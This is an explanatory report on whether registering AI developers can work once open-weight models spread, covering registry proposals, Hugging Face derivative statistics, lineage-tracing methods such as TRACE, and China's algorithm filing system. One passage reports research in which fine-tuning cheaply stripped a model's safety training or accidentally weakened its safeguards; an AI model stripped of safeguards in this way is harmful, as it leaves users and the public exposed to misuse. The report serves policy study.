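# Can registering AI developers work once open-weight models and fine-tunes spread?

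## What registration is for, and what open weights change

AI registration is a legal duty to give a public authority identifying information about an AI developer, model, service or use. The authority keeps this information in a register so that officials who find a problem can find whoever is responsible. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several American cities run registers of algorithms. Canada announced its first federal register in November 2025.

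Registration is an old tool that suits things that stay with their owners, such as companies and factories. But developers publish many AI models as files that anyone can download, alter and reissue under another name, so a correctly registered model can have a great many unregistered derivatives. Registration can mean several different arrangements, and whether it still works in these conditions depends on what it is meant to do.

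### Registration, licence, notification, listing

When a company registers, it has to name an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so a regulator or an injured customer knows where to send a lawsuit. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its elementary example of registration. A register also supplies names, which make it possible to tell that faulty-device reports from several hospitals all concern the same device. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to AI, where officials without registered names may struggle to work out which system an incident report refers to and which developer to contact.

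Guha and colleagues, mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, distinguish registration from licensing by what the authority must do. Under registration, the authority receives information and can punish people who fail to send it, but nobody needs its permission to act. For example, the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department within ten days. Wilful failure to register can bring up to five years in prison, but the Department does not decide whether the person is fit for the work. Under licensing, an activity is prohibited until the authority permits it. A company may not sell a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials and, in some cases, inspected the manufacturer.

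A notification is narrower than registration because it reports a specific event or fact and need not lead to a standing list. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Organisations have no duty to join a voluntary listing, which is how Pi and colleagues classify the Dutch algorithm register. An organisation's absence from such a list does not show that it uses no algorithms.

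Official names are a poor guide to whether a government is registering or licensing. American pesticide "registration" ends in an approval decision based on costs and benefits, so it is effectively a licence. China's fuller filing procedure can stop a service from launching, and Pi and colleagues describe it as pre-market approval. The British register, compulsory for central government, involves no review by a regulator and no penalties. The difference matters a good deal for open weights, because a licensing authority has at least one chance to refuse, while a registration authority has only its records, which are of little use once they stop being complete or accurate.

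### Weights, and what people make from them

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. OpenAI's GPT-3 models had between 125 million and 175 billion of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but usually not the training data and code. For that reason, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not call most such models open-source. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without asking the developer. Most people get the weights from a host, a site that stores and distributes models, the best known of which is Hugging Face.

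They can also use it as a base model and make a derivative from it. A fine-tune is a model given further training, typically on a much smaller set of data. Doctors might train a general chatbot on clinical guidelines until it handles medical questions well; Meditron, one of the examples in Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, is a medical model of this kind. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour and does nothing without it. A painter could train one on scans of her own watercolours, and an image generator would then imitate her style. (LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common type.)

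A quantization is a copy of a model that stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, so that a model built for a server fits on a laptop. Unsloth, a community account on Hugging Face, publishes such copies in bulk. A merge combines the weights of two or more related models arithmetically, often by averaging them, with no further training. For example, someone might average a fine-tune that writes good Spanish with one that writes good code, hoping to get a model that does both.

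Some of these changes are trivial and some are serious, and the file name isn't enough to tell which. Williams and colleagues cite research finding that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities, and others in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A derivative can therefore differ from its base model in the properties that made the base model worth registering.

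### A national registry for large models

In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a register for only the most powerful models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models, and that company executives alone should not decide what to disclose. They wanted the threshold set slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers above it would describe in confidence each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and data files. Inadequate or deceptive descriptions would bring substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register.

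The proposal also made it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Most of the enforcement comes from this rule, because it binds buyers of AI services as well as sellers. Every customer therefore has a reason to ask a developer for proof of registration, and the state need not find every offender itself. The rule also gives removal from the register some force, since a developer struck off would lose the right to sell. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most of those who complied would mean no harm. They counted this as a benefit, because companies that did not register would attract scrutiny. They presented registration as a basis for licensing that governments might add later, and attached no other substantive requirements to it.

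The idea has since moved towards law in places, for instance in New York's disclosure duty for frontier developers. The fullest design, however, is still the one by McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield and who worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. They give a register four objectives:

1. to let governments monitor frontier models and their risks;
2. to let enforcers pinpoint the models to which a rule applies;
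3. to give legislators a basis for new rules aimed at particular capabilities or characteristics;
4. to build technical expertise inside the public service.

The information they would collect follows from these aims. A developer would need a legal identity and would give an address and an emergency contact. For each model, it would report the number of parameters and the training compute to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. It would also report the kinds of data used, a high-level description of the architecture, the total capacity of its computing clusters, its security measures, any test results, the model's purposes, and how it will monitor the model after release. It would have to state whether the weights, training data and source code are public. McKernon and colleagues leave out the location of data centres because it could attract saboteurs. At first, they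 also leave out the sources and copyright status of training data, because they expected companies to resist.

Much of the design comes from other industries. The European Union's REACH regulation makes chemical suppliers register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle listed pathogens and toxins, with inspections and background checks. McKernon and colleagues take the idea of a family from drug regulation. The FDA lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they share an active ingredient and differ only in strength, and a developer could similarly place many versions of a model under one entry. It would have to make a complete new submission only when a version exceeded the family's best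 by, say, 20% in size, compute or data. The duty on customers to check for registration also has precedents, such as banks' identity checks on account holders and the American system employers use to confirm that a worker may legally be hired.

### How many models, and in whose hands

Both proposals assumed that the register would be short. McKernon and colleagues did not want to fill it with "thousands of low-risk AI models", and noted that only a "handful of leading labs" could build frontier models. They set their example thresholds to exclude everything released before 2024: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ tokens (word fragments) of training data or 10¹² active parameters. The compute threshold was lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models that were trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons, or that were shown to make work in those fields easier.

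Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, were less confident that same year that the list of registered models would be short. Hugging Face then held over 120,000 models, and they warned that even a small proportion of these could overwhelm a registration system. Hugging Face's count for summer 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, includes 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The assumption of a short list still holds fairly well if it covers only original models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, tracks only about 1,500 mainline models, and far fewer would cross a frontier threshold.

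A large number of developers need not make a register unworkable. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, had more than 18,000 client organisations by late 2023. Because the models stay on Microsoft's servers, the company could give a regulator a list of these customers and cut off any of them.

The proposals' assumption about control fails for open-weight models. Each proposal assumes that the developer can answer for the model after release, keep its entry accurate and, if necessary, take it off the market. A developer who has published the weights can do little of this. The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal writes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, July 2026) that once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model or ensure that its safeguards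 stay in place.

McKernon and colleagues would have developers report which safety indicators they track after release and what they do when an indicator crosses a limit. Developers can't track these indicators for copies running on other people's computers. Chae and colleagues find that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or remedy what others do with them. They also find that written conditions don't make up for this, since only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came with an acceptable-use policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also acknowledges the difficulty, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the code turns instead to safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

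Corrections have the same problem. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a repaired version and update the register, as McKernon and colleagues would require twice a year, but the flawed version keeps circulating and the updated entry no longer describes it. Removal from the register stops a company from selling access but does not affect the copies that thousands of people already have.

Open weights also weaken the customer check. A firm that buys access to a closed model can ask the seller for a registration number. A firm that downloads a fine-tune from a pseudonymous account may have nobody to ask, and may not know which base model the fine-tune came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that open-weight models spread through channels as different as Hugging Face and dark-web forums. It lists some technical means of tracing them, including watermarks in the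 weights and methods for inferring whether one model came from another. But these methods need someone who already has the suspect copy and a reason to examine it.

McKernon and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They write that nobody can control open models after deployment, so regulators should verify them beforehand and to higher standards. This is reasonable, because an entry made before release records who published the model and what tests it had passed, and that record is arguably more useful when release is irreversible. Refusing release could also cause harm, since closing off open weights may push the activity into "less visible and less governable spaces", as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) puts it. However, McKernon and colleagues' rule on model families suits a developer that reissues its own model and offers little help when a stranger reissues it. The stranger's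 fine-tune adds almost no compute, so on a count of new training alone it falls below every threshold, and the original developer may never hear of it. Leaving derivatives out keeps the registry short, but it was safe only while the original developer could answer for them.

### Five questions for any register

How well a particular register copes with copying depends on its answers to five questions.

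1. Who must register? American securities law requires registration of the company and also of each class of securities it sells. For AI the candidates include the developer of the base model, the person who alters it, the organisation that uses the result and the host that stores the file.
2. What triggers the duty? REACH counts tonnes. A rule that counts training compute passes over most fine-tunes, whereas a rule that looks to sale or use applies however the model came about.
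3. What does the register record? A contact address lets an official write to somebody. A record of lineage, the chain of parents from which a derivative descends, would let the official trace a harmful model back to its source, or warn the makers of its descendants about a flaw.
4. What happens when someone copies or alters the model? The old entry might cover the new version, or the person who made the change might owe a new one. Where the rules are silent, the altered model has no entry and nobody has broken the law.
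5. Who would notice a missing entry? Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must post results in a federal database. Almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, despite possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day, and officials shied away from punishing anyone. An outsider could at least count those gaps, because the trials were known to exist. An unregistered fine-tune on a private computer leaves no gap to count.

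## Derivative models on Hugging Face

Nobody can count the fine-tunes that stay on private computers, but many people upload theirs. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, where every model has a repository, a folder of files with its own web page. Anyone can count these pages and read what the uploaders wrote on them. They are the best available evidence on how many derivatives exist, who makes them, and how often an official could trace one back to a registered base model.

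### How many there are

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its report of 14 August 2026, with Google's models second at 82,506. Constellation Research quotes the report as putting Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta's must be about 58,000. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, which Hugging Face takes as a sign that growth does not depend only on new releases. Hugging Face published its next report on 30 November. A Chinese news summary of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), gives more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, roughly what that daily rate would predict.

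The number of public models across the whole site also rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in seven months, or about 2,500 a day, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. If Alibaba had to list Qwen's derivatives in the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose, each list would be missing about 35,000 models by the time the next was due.

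In an emailed statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives above 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face counts only models on its own site, while Alibaba also runs a distribution platform, ModelScope. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, likewise describes the 151,448 as the number "on Hugging Face alone". None of these sources explains how Alibaba counts derivatives, but models on ModelScope probably make up part of the difference.

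A looser definition could account for some of the rest. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found that by mid-2025 about 113,000 models named a Qwen model as their base, while more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. Alibaba's count has also grown much faster than Hugging Face's. A company profile on the World Internet Conference site (2025) gave over 170,000 derivatives in November 2025, so Alibaba's count has risen by about 130,000 in under nine months, or about 500 a day. A law requiring developers to report their derivatives would have to define "derivative" and name the platforms, since two honest counts of the same family can differ by a factor of two.

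### What kinds of derivative they are

People use different companies' models in quite different ways. The counts below group derivatives by the relation to the base model that each uploader declared. The Qwen total is lower than the one in the August report. If the growth rate above held, the total dates from about May 2026.

| Maker of the base models | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantizations | Other |
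|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 |
| Meta (without its Facebook account) | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 |

Seven in ten Qwen derivatives are adapters. For Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, the share is 97%. The sexual-deepfake add-ons that have drawn regulators' attention are also adapters for image generators.

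An adapter is in one respect the easiest derivative to trace, because an uploader who wants anyone to use it has to name the base model to load. A fine-tune uploaded as a complete set of weights runs by itself, so its uploader can leave out the parent model without losing users. About a fifth of Qwen derivatives are fine-tunes, compared with more than half of Meta's.

The counts in the quantization column are almost certainly too low. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the usual file format for running compressed models on a personal computer, about three times the table's 9,564 quantizations. GGUF files can also hold uncompressed weights, and some of the conversions may start from other people's Qwen fine-tunes or come from uploaders who never declared a parent model. The table does not list merges, so they must either fall under "other" or go uncounted.

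### Who makes them

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure whose models people download. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Trained annotators looked up further details, such as which model each one descended from, for the 2,875 models that had reached the top 200 in at least one week, because the site's own records often lack this information.

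Companies accounted for 69% of downloads in this group up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. Individuals with no declared affiliation rose from about 17% to 39% over the same period, and volunteer groups went from nothing to nearly 10%. A register designed for companies would therefore have to deal with many people known to the public only by a username.

Some of the most popular accounts only convert existing base models so that they load faster, fit on a laptop or work with a particular program. Three such accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers, because most people can't run a large model until somebody has repackaged it.

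Demand for quantized models comes from the growing size of models. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Quantized models went from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The original developers do little of the quantizing themselves. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models.

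Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop usually has a copy that a third party made. If Alibaba corrects a flaw, that person gets the correction only after the third party converts the files again. Unsloth, one such third party, makes compressed copies that are popular starting points for fine-tuning, and it was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August report. Many models that descend from Qwen therefore name Unsloth as their parent, and an official tracing them would have to go one step further to reach Alibaba.

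Longpre and colleagues faced the same problem in deciding whether to credit downloads of an adapted model to the adapter or to the maker of the base model. They regard both answers as valid and choose between them depending on the analysis. A regulator setting up a register has to make the same choice, which determines whom it contacts about an adapted model.

Large companies make derivatives too. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new open models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. Both sell chips, and according to The AI Wire, hardware vendors use open weights to show what their chips can do. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters this year were built on Chinese ones. In such cases the regulator can find the American company, though the original model's developer is abroad.

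### How few of them people download

According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models. If these figures are right, a regulator could cover nearly all downloads by covering only those models.

The first figure does not fit the earlier study. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads in August 2025. The 2026 figures put only about 426,000 above that line a year later, even though the site had a million more models. Lifetime downloads cannot go down, so unless people deleted several hundred thousand fairly popular models, the two counts must use different rules. The only rule Longpre and colleagues spell out is counting one download per user per day, which should have left fewer models above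 the line, not more. It would be unwise to base a legal threshold on either number.

There is still strong evidence that downloads are heavily concentrated. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues annotated made up about 0.15% of the models on Hugging Face and accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4% of that group's downloads, and the top ten had 24.8%.

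Download counts are a poor guide to which models matter. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, which makes the count very noisy. Automated software adds to the noise. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose routine tests fetch a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. None of the 25 most-downloaded models dates from 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. One of them, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. A register that started with the most-downloaded models would fill up with old search components and miss most of the models that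 worry regulators.

Models counted as unused can still matter. A company might download a fine-tune once and offer it to a million customers. An adapter with 150 downloads counts as unused on this measure, but 150 people with a tool for making fake nude pictures could do a lot of damage.

### What uploaders record about parentage

Hugging Face lets an uploader name a model's parent in the model card, the document that describes the model on its page. The site turns the entry into a tag showing the parent's name and whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. Its lists of derivatives depend on these tags. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the entry is optional, uploaders fill it in themselves and nobody checks it. Errors can happen without bad intent. An uploader may forget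 the field or mistype it, and someone else may upload the same model again without it. Software also sometimes fills in the entry badly. For example, one adapter on the site in August 2026 listed its parent as a folder on the machine that trained it, which gives other people little help in identifying the parent.

The largest study of these records is Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They collected the tags of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and requested every model card. They then linked each model to its declared parents to form family trees, and compared the tags and cards of related models.

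IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, has one of the smaller trees, with 147 members. The tree was five generations deep when Laufer and colleagues recorded it. IBM's base model has eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, and one has far more descendants than the other. If IBM registered Granite 3.1, its entry would describe only the base model and not the 146 derivatives, many of which other developers made.

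Most families are wide and shallow, with a popular base and many direct children, though a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. Shallow families are easier to trace because a single correct tag is enough to reach the base model. However, the tags cover only the links that uploaders declared, which Laufer and colleagues list among the limits of their study. They treat two Qwen 1.5 models from the same developer that differ only in size as founders of separate families, because neither names the other as its parent.

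About 33% of the models have no model card. Most of these have no recorded relatives, whereas a model inside a family almost always has a card, even if it is only a few characters long. This is partly automatic, since uploaders declare a parent in the card. The models without cards are therefore an unknown mixture of original models, abandoned experiments and derivatives whose makers wrote nothing, and the records give no way to separate them.

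When a derivative has a model card, the card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 23% of parent-child pairs, the two models declare different tasks, so a register entry that listed the base model's uses would be wrong for nearly a quarter of its children.

Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that they differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When a child of a Gemma model declares a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.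 Some children of models whose licences ban commercial use also appear under licences that allow it.

A licence label that differs from the parent's does not prove that anyone broke the law, since the uploader may have had permission or may have picked the most familiar name from a menu. But Laufer and colleagues think that many of these changes may violate the parent's terms, and that developers feel more pressure towards openness than fear of being sued. A regulator could try to fill the gaps in a register by asking base-model developers to write a duty into their licences, so that anyone who alters the model must name its parent and pass on the same duty. These findings weaken that remedy. About one licence in seven changes at each step, so if the steps are independent, more than half of all five-step chains would contain at least one change. Most chains are shorter than that, and not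 every change drops a condition, so the duty would be lost less often than this figure suggests, though probably most often among people with something to hide.

### Working out the parent from the model itself

If the records are missing or wrong, an investigator can look for evidence in the model. Ogawa and colleagues give several reasons for wanting to know which of two models descends from the other, not just that they are related. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular base model may want to check that the contractor used it. A rights holder has to show that the other model came from its own, and not the reverse. Flaws also travel in one direction, from parent to child, and Ogawa and colleagues cite work in which attacks developed on a base model transferred better to its fine-tunes than to unrelated models.

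The TRACE method relies on a side effect of training. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability the model assigns to them, and part of that increase remains if somebody then fine-tunes the result on something else. A model therefore carries traces of its own training and that of the models it was fine-tuned from. The method has four steps.

1. The investigator assembles the models to sort, a list of the tasks anyone used to fine-tune them, and 100 sample questions and answers for each task.
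2. For every model and every sample, the investigator supplies the question and the fixed answer and reads off the probability that the model gives to each word fragment of the answer. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how well the model fits the sample.
3. For each ordered pair of models, the investigator subtracts the possible parent's average fit on each task from the possible child's. The result is a list of rises and falls, one per task.
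4. Each pair gets a score: the largest rise, minus either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever of the two is bigger. A standard algorithm then finds the family tree whose links have the highest total score.

The score is high when the child model has improved on exactly one task and stayed level on the others, as one round of fine-tuning should produce. For example, one person might fine-tune a base model on maths problems, and two others might then train the result further, one on translation and the other on summaries. The table shows invented but typical numbers for an investigator looking for the translation model's parent.

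| Possible parent | Change on maths | Change on translation | Change on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model (the true parent) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Base model (the grandparent) | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Summary model (the sibling) | 0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The grandparent loses points because two tasks improved, and the sibling loses points because one got worse. The same sum also shows which of two models is the parent. If the investigator tests the translation model as a possible parent of the maths model, the only change is a fall of 0.6 on translation, so the score is −0.6.

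Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 family trees, most with seven members, which they built by fine-tuning two Llama models and one Qwen model on seven tasks such as maths problems, translation and summarising news. When they probed the models with the fine-tuning examples, TRACE identified the right parent 74% of the time. Picking a parent at random would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-member tree, and always naming the base model would be right about 32% of the time. A simpler method, which starts from a known base model and links the models whose outputs agree most, reached 62%.

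With fresh examples of the same kind, accuracy fell to 55.8%, against 50.7% for the simpler method. For models descended from the larger Llama model, the method's accuracy was 23%, worse than naming the base model every time. This seems to be because the method detects how well a model has memorised particular examples more than how good it is at the task. With fresh examples, the method recognised 46% of a model's earlier ancestors, down from 92%. An official investigating a stranger's fine-tune would normally have only fresh examples to work with. Even among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to under 40% in 2025.

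TRACE's assumptions are a bigger problem than its accuracy. It requires the investigator to know every task used anywhere in the tree, and it cannot handle merges, because a merged model has two or more parents. It also needs the identity of the original base model, although Ogawa and colleagues' method for guessing it was right in 22 of 25 trials with the training examples and 15 of 25 without them. Most importantly, it assumes that the set contains every model in the family, which will often be false on Hugging Face because people keep intermediate versions private and publish the last one. The algorithm assigns every model except the base a parent from the set, so if the true parent is missing, it will name the next most plausible candidate. A regulator who relied on that answer could contact the wrong person.

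Tracing how models are related is much easier with access to their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so related models have similar weights. Ogawa and colleagues compared weights as a reference test on their trees and recovered every link. The links alone do not show which model is the parent, but an investigator who knows the base model can work outwards from it. MoTHer, an earlier method they describe, tries to identify the parent without that knowledge, using a statistic about how the weights are distributed.

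This result is promising for tracing published derivatives, because anyone can download an open model's weights and compare them with those of its supposed parent. A regulator could use the method to check the parent that an uploader declared, or to test a few likely parents when none was declared. Laufer and colleagues note that each model's configuration file lists details such as its vocabulary size and internal dimensions, which would help narrow down the candidates. However, the perfect score came from small, complete trees whose models were all trained with the same settings and never disguised, so it shows only what is possible under those conditions.

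Other methods need the original developer's cooperation. The developer can compute a fingerprint from its model's weights before release, or make the model watermark its text, and later look for either in a suspect copy. Both methods work only if the mark survives further training. A register could ask for this cooperation at registration, while the developer is still dealing with the authority.

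### An investigator with only a chat window

Many derivatives never appear on a site like Hugging Face. A company can download an open model, fine-tune it on its own machines and offer the result as a chatbot. An official can question the chatbot but has no weights to compare. TRACE doesn't work here either, since it needs the probability the model assigns to each word fragment in an answer the investigator chooses. Some programming interfaces supply these probabilities, but an ordinary chat window does not.

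The remaining option is to compare the text that models produce. Ogawa and colleagues describe two such methods. Model Provenance Testing, by Nikolic and colleagues, checks how often a suspect model and one possible relative predict the same next word, and whether they agree more often than models known to be unrelated. PhyloLM, by Yax and colleagues, compares text from a whole group of models and arranges the models in a tree by similarity.

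Suppose an official suspects that a homework chatbot is a version of Qwen. She could give the same few hundred prompts to the chatbot, Qwen and several unrelated models, then compare the answers. If the chatbot matched Qwen far more often than the unrelated models did, she would have fair evidence that the two belong to the same family. The company's hidden instructions or a filter on the answers could make the comparison less reliable, and a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. Asking the chatbot what it is would add little, because fine-tuning can change its answer.

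Agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so she could not use it to tell which model was derived from the other. Release dates might settle that for Qwen itself, if Qwen came out first, but they wouldn't show whether the company started from Alibaba's original, Unsloth's copy or one of the tens of thousands of fine-tunes in between. PhyloLM's tree has the same limitation, because it has no root and places every model it examines at the tip of a branch, so none appears as another's ancestor. She also could not learn from the text who did the fine-tuning, what data they used, or whether they removed the safety training on purpose. To find out, she would need to identify the company behind the website and have the power to make it answer.

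## China's algorithm filing system

Since 2022, many online services in China have had to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and show users the filing number. An official who comes across an unfamiliar chatbot should find this number on its website, with a link to a government page naming the company that runs it. Because whoever offers the service must file, the official can find the company without first working out where its model came from.

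### Who files, and when

The system began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work, such as software that assigns orders to delivery riders (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2022). A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could shape what people think or get them to act together. The rules do not define either phrase.

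A second set of rules extended the system to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI that produces text, voices, music, images or virtual people. These rules, published by the CAC (国家网信办) as *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, think the rules may cover short-video platforms, AI dubbing tools and virtual idols. The rules also require filings from "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind other companies' services, according to the summary of Article 19 in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

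A company must file within ten working days of starting the service. The regulator, the CAC, then has 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry, or to explain which papers are missing. The company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if the service closes. The written rules allow refusal only for incomplete papers, and the service is already running by then, so formally this is registration rather than licensing. But the CAC can later carry out its own security assessment and order the company to fix any problems it finds.

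The penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and a temporary ban on posting new information. The CAC can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false documents.

### What the public sees and what the regulator keeps

In its guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) lists four documents a company needs for filing: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to make public.

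IKEA's entry for the "smart shopper" in its Chinese shopping app is a typical example of the public part. The consultancy Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected it along with several thousand others, and gives these fields:

1. **Filing number:** 310104755117001240013. The first two digits are the official code for Shanghai, and the "24" near the end appears to be the year. The Australian design company Canva has five entries whose numbers differ only in the last two digits, so most of the number seems to identify the company.
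2. **Approval date and algorithm name.** These let an official tell one of a company's algorithms from another.
3. **Owner and province.** For IKEA, these lead to a legal entity in Shanghai that the authorities can summon or fine.
4. **Description.** The algorithm recommends products, compares them and summarises customers' reviews.
5. **Type of customer.** IKEA's algorithm serves consumers. Other entries cover tools that a company sells to developers.
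6. **Where users meet it.** Entries for consumer services name the app or website, here IKEA's shopping app.

Entries for recommendation algorithms say a little more about how the algorithm works, though not much. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examined the first 30, which the CAC published in August 2022. Each was usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, described its list of trending searches with what amounts to a formula:

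score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this. The formula also omits the 2022 rules' requirements that platforms have a way for staff to intervene by hand and that they promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in places such as trending searches.

Sheehan and Du inferred from screenshots in the filing website's user manual that the regulator receives more than it publishes. Companies must name every data set they used for training, whether open-source or their own, and say where it came from. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentions sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and on risk prevention but does not show them. Sheehan and Du found no sign that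 companies were handing over their code, which some foreign commentators had assumed they were doing.

### How large the register is, and what outsiders learned from it

The register grew quickly after the rules on synthetic media took effect. The batch published in August 2024 added 487 deep-synthesis algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert. By April 2025, Trivium China counted 3,234 deep-synthesis algorithms, plus 505 records from the separate procedure for generative AI services.

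These records are a better guide to which developers are active than to which are most capable. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, while DeepSeek had three. Trivium China traced about 22% of the records to organisations with ties to the state and 19 records to foreign multinationals. IKEA was one of those multinationals, which suggests that companies, or the officials who advise them, interpret "public opinion properties" very broadly.

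In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian uses more than 6,000 generative and deep-synthesis records up to November 2025 to argue that private companies, not the state, lead AI development in China. Five provinces and cities had over 80% of the models and deployments in the generative part of the data. Qian warns against reading the filing counts as a measure of pure innovation, because dozens of cities pay one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for a filing. The largest reward is fifty times the maximum fine in the 2022 rules.

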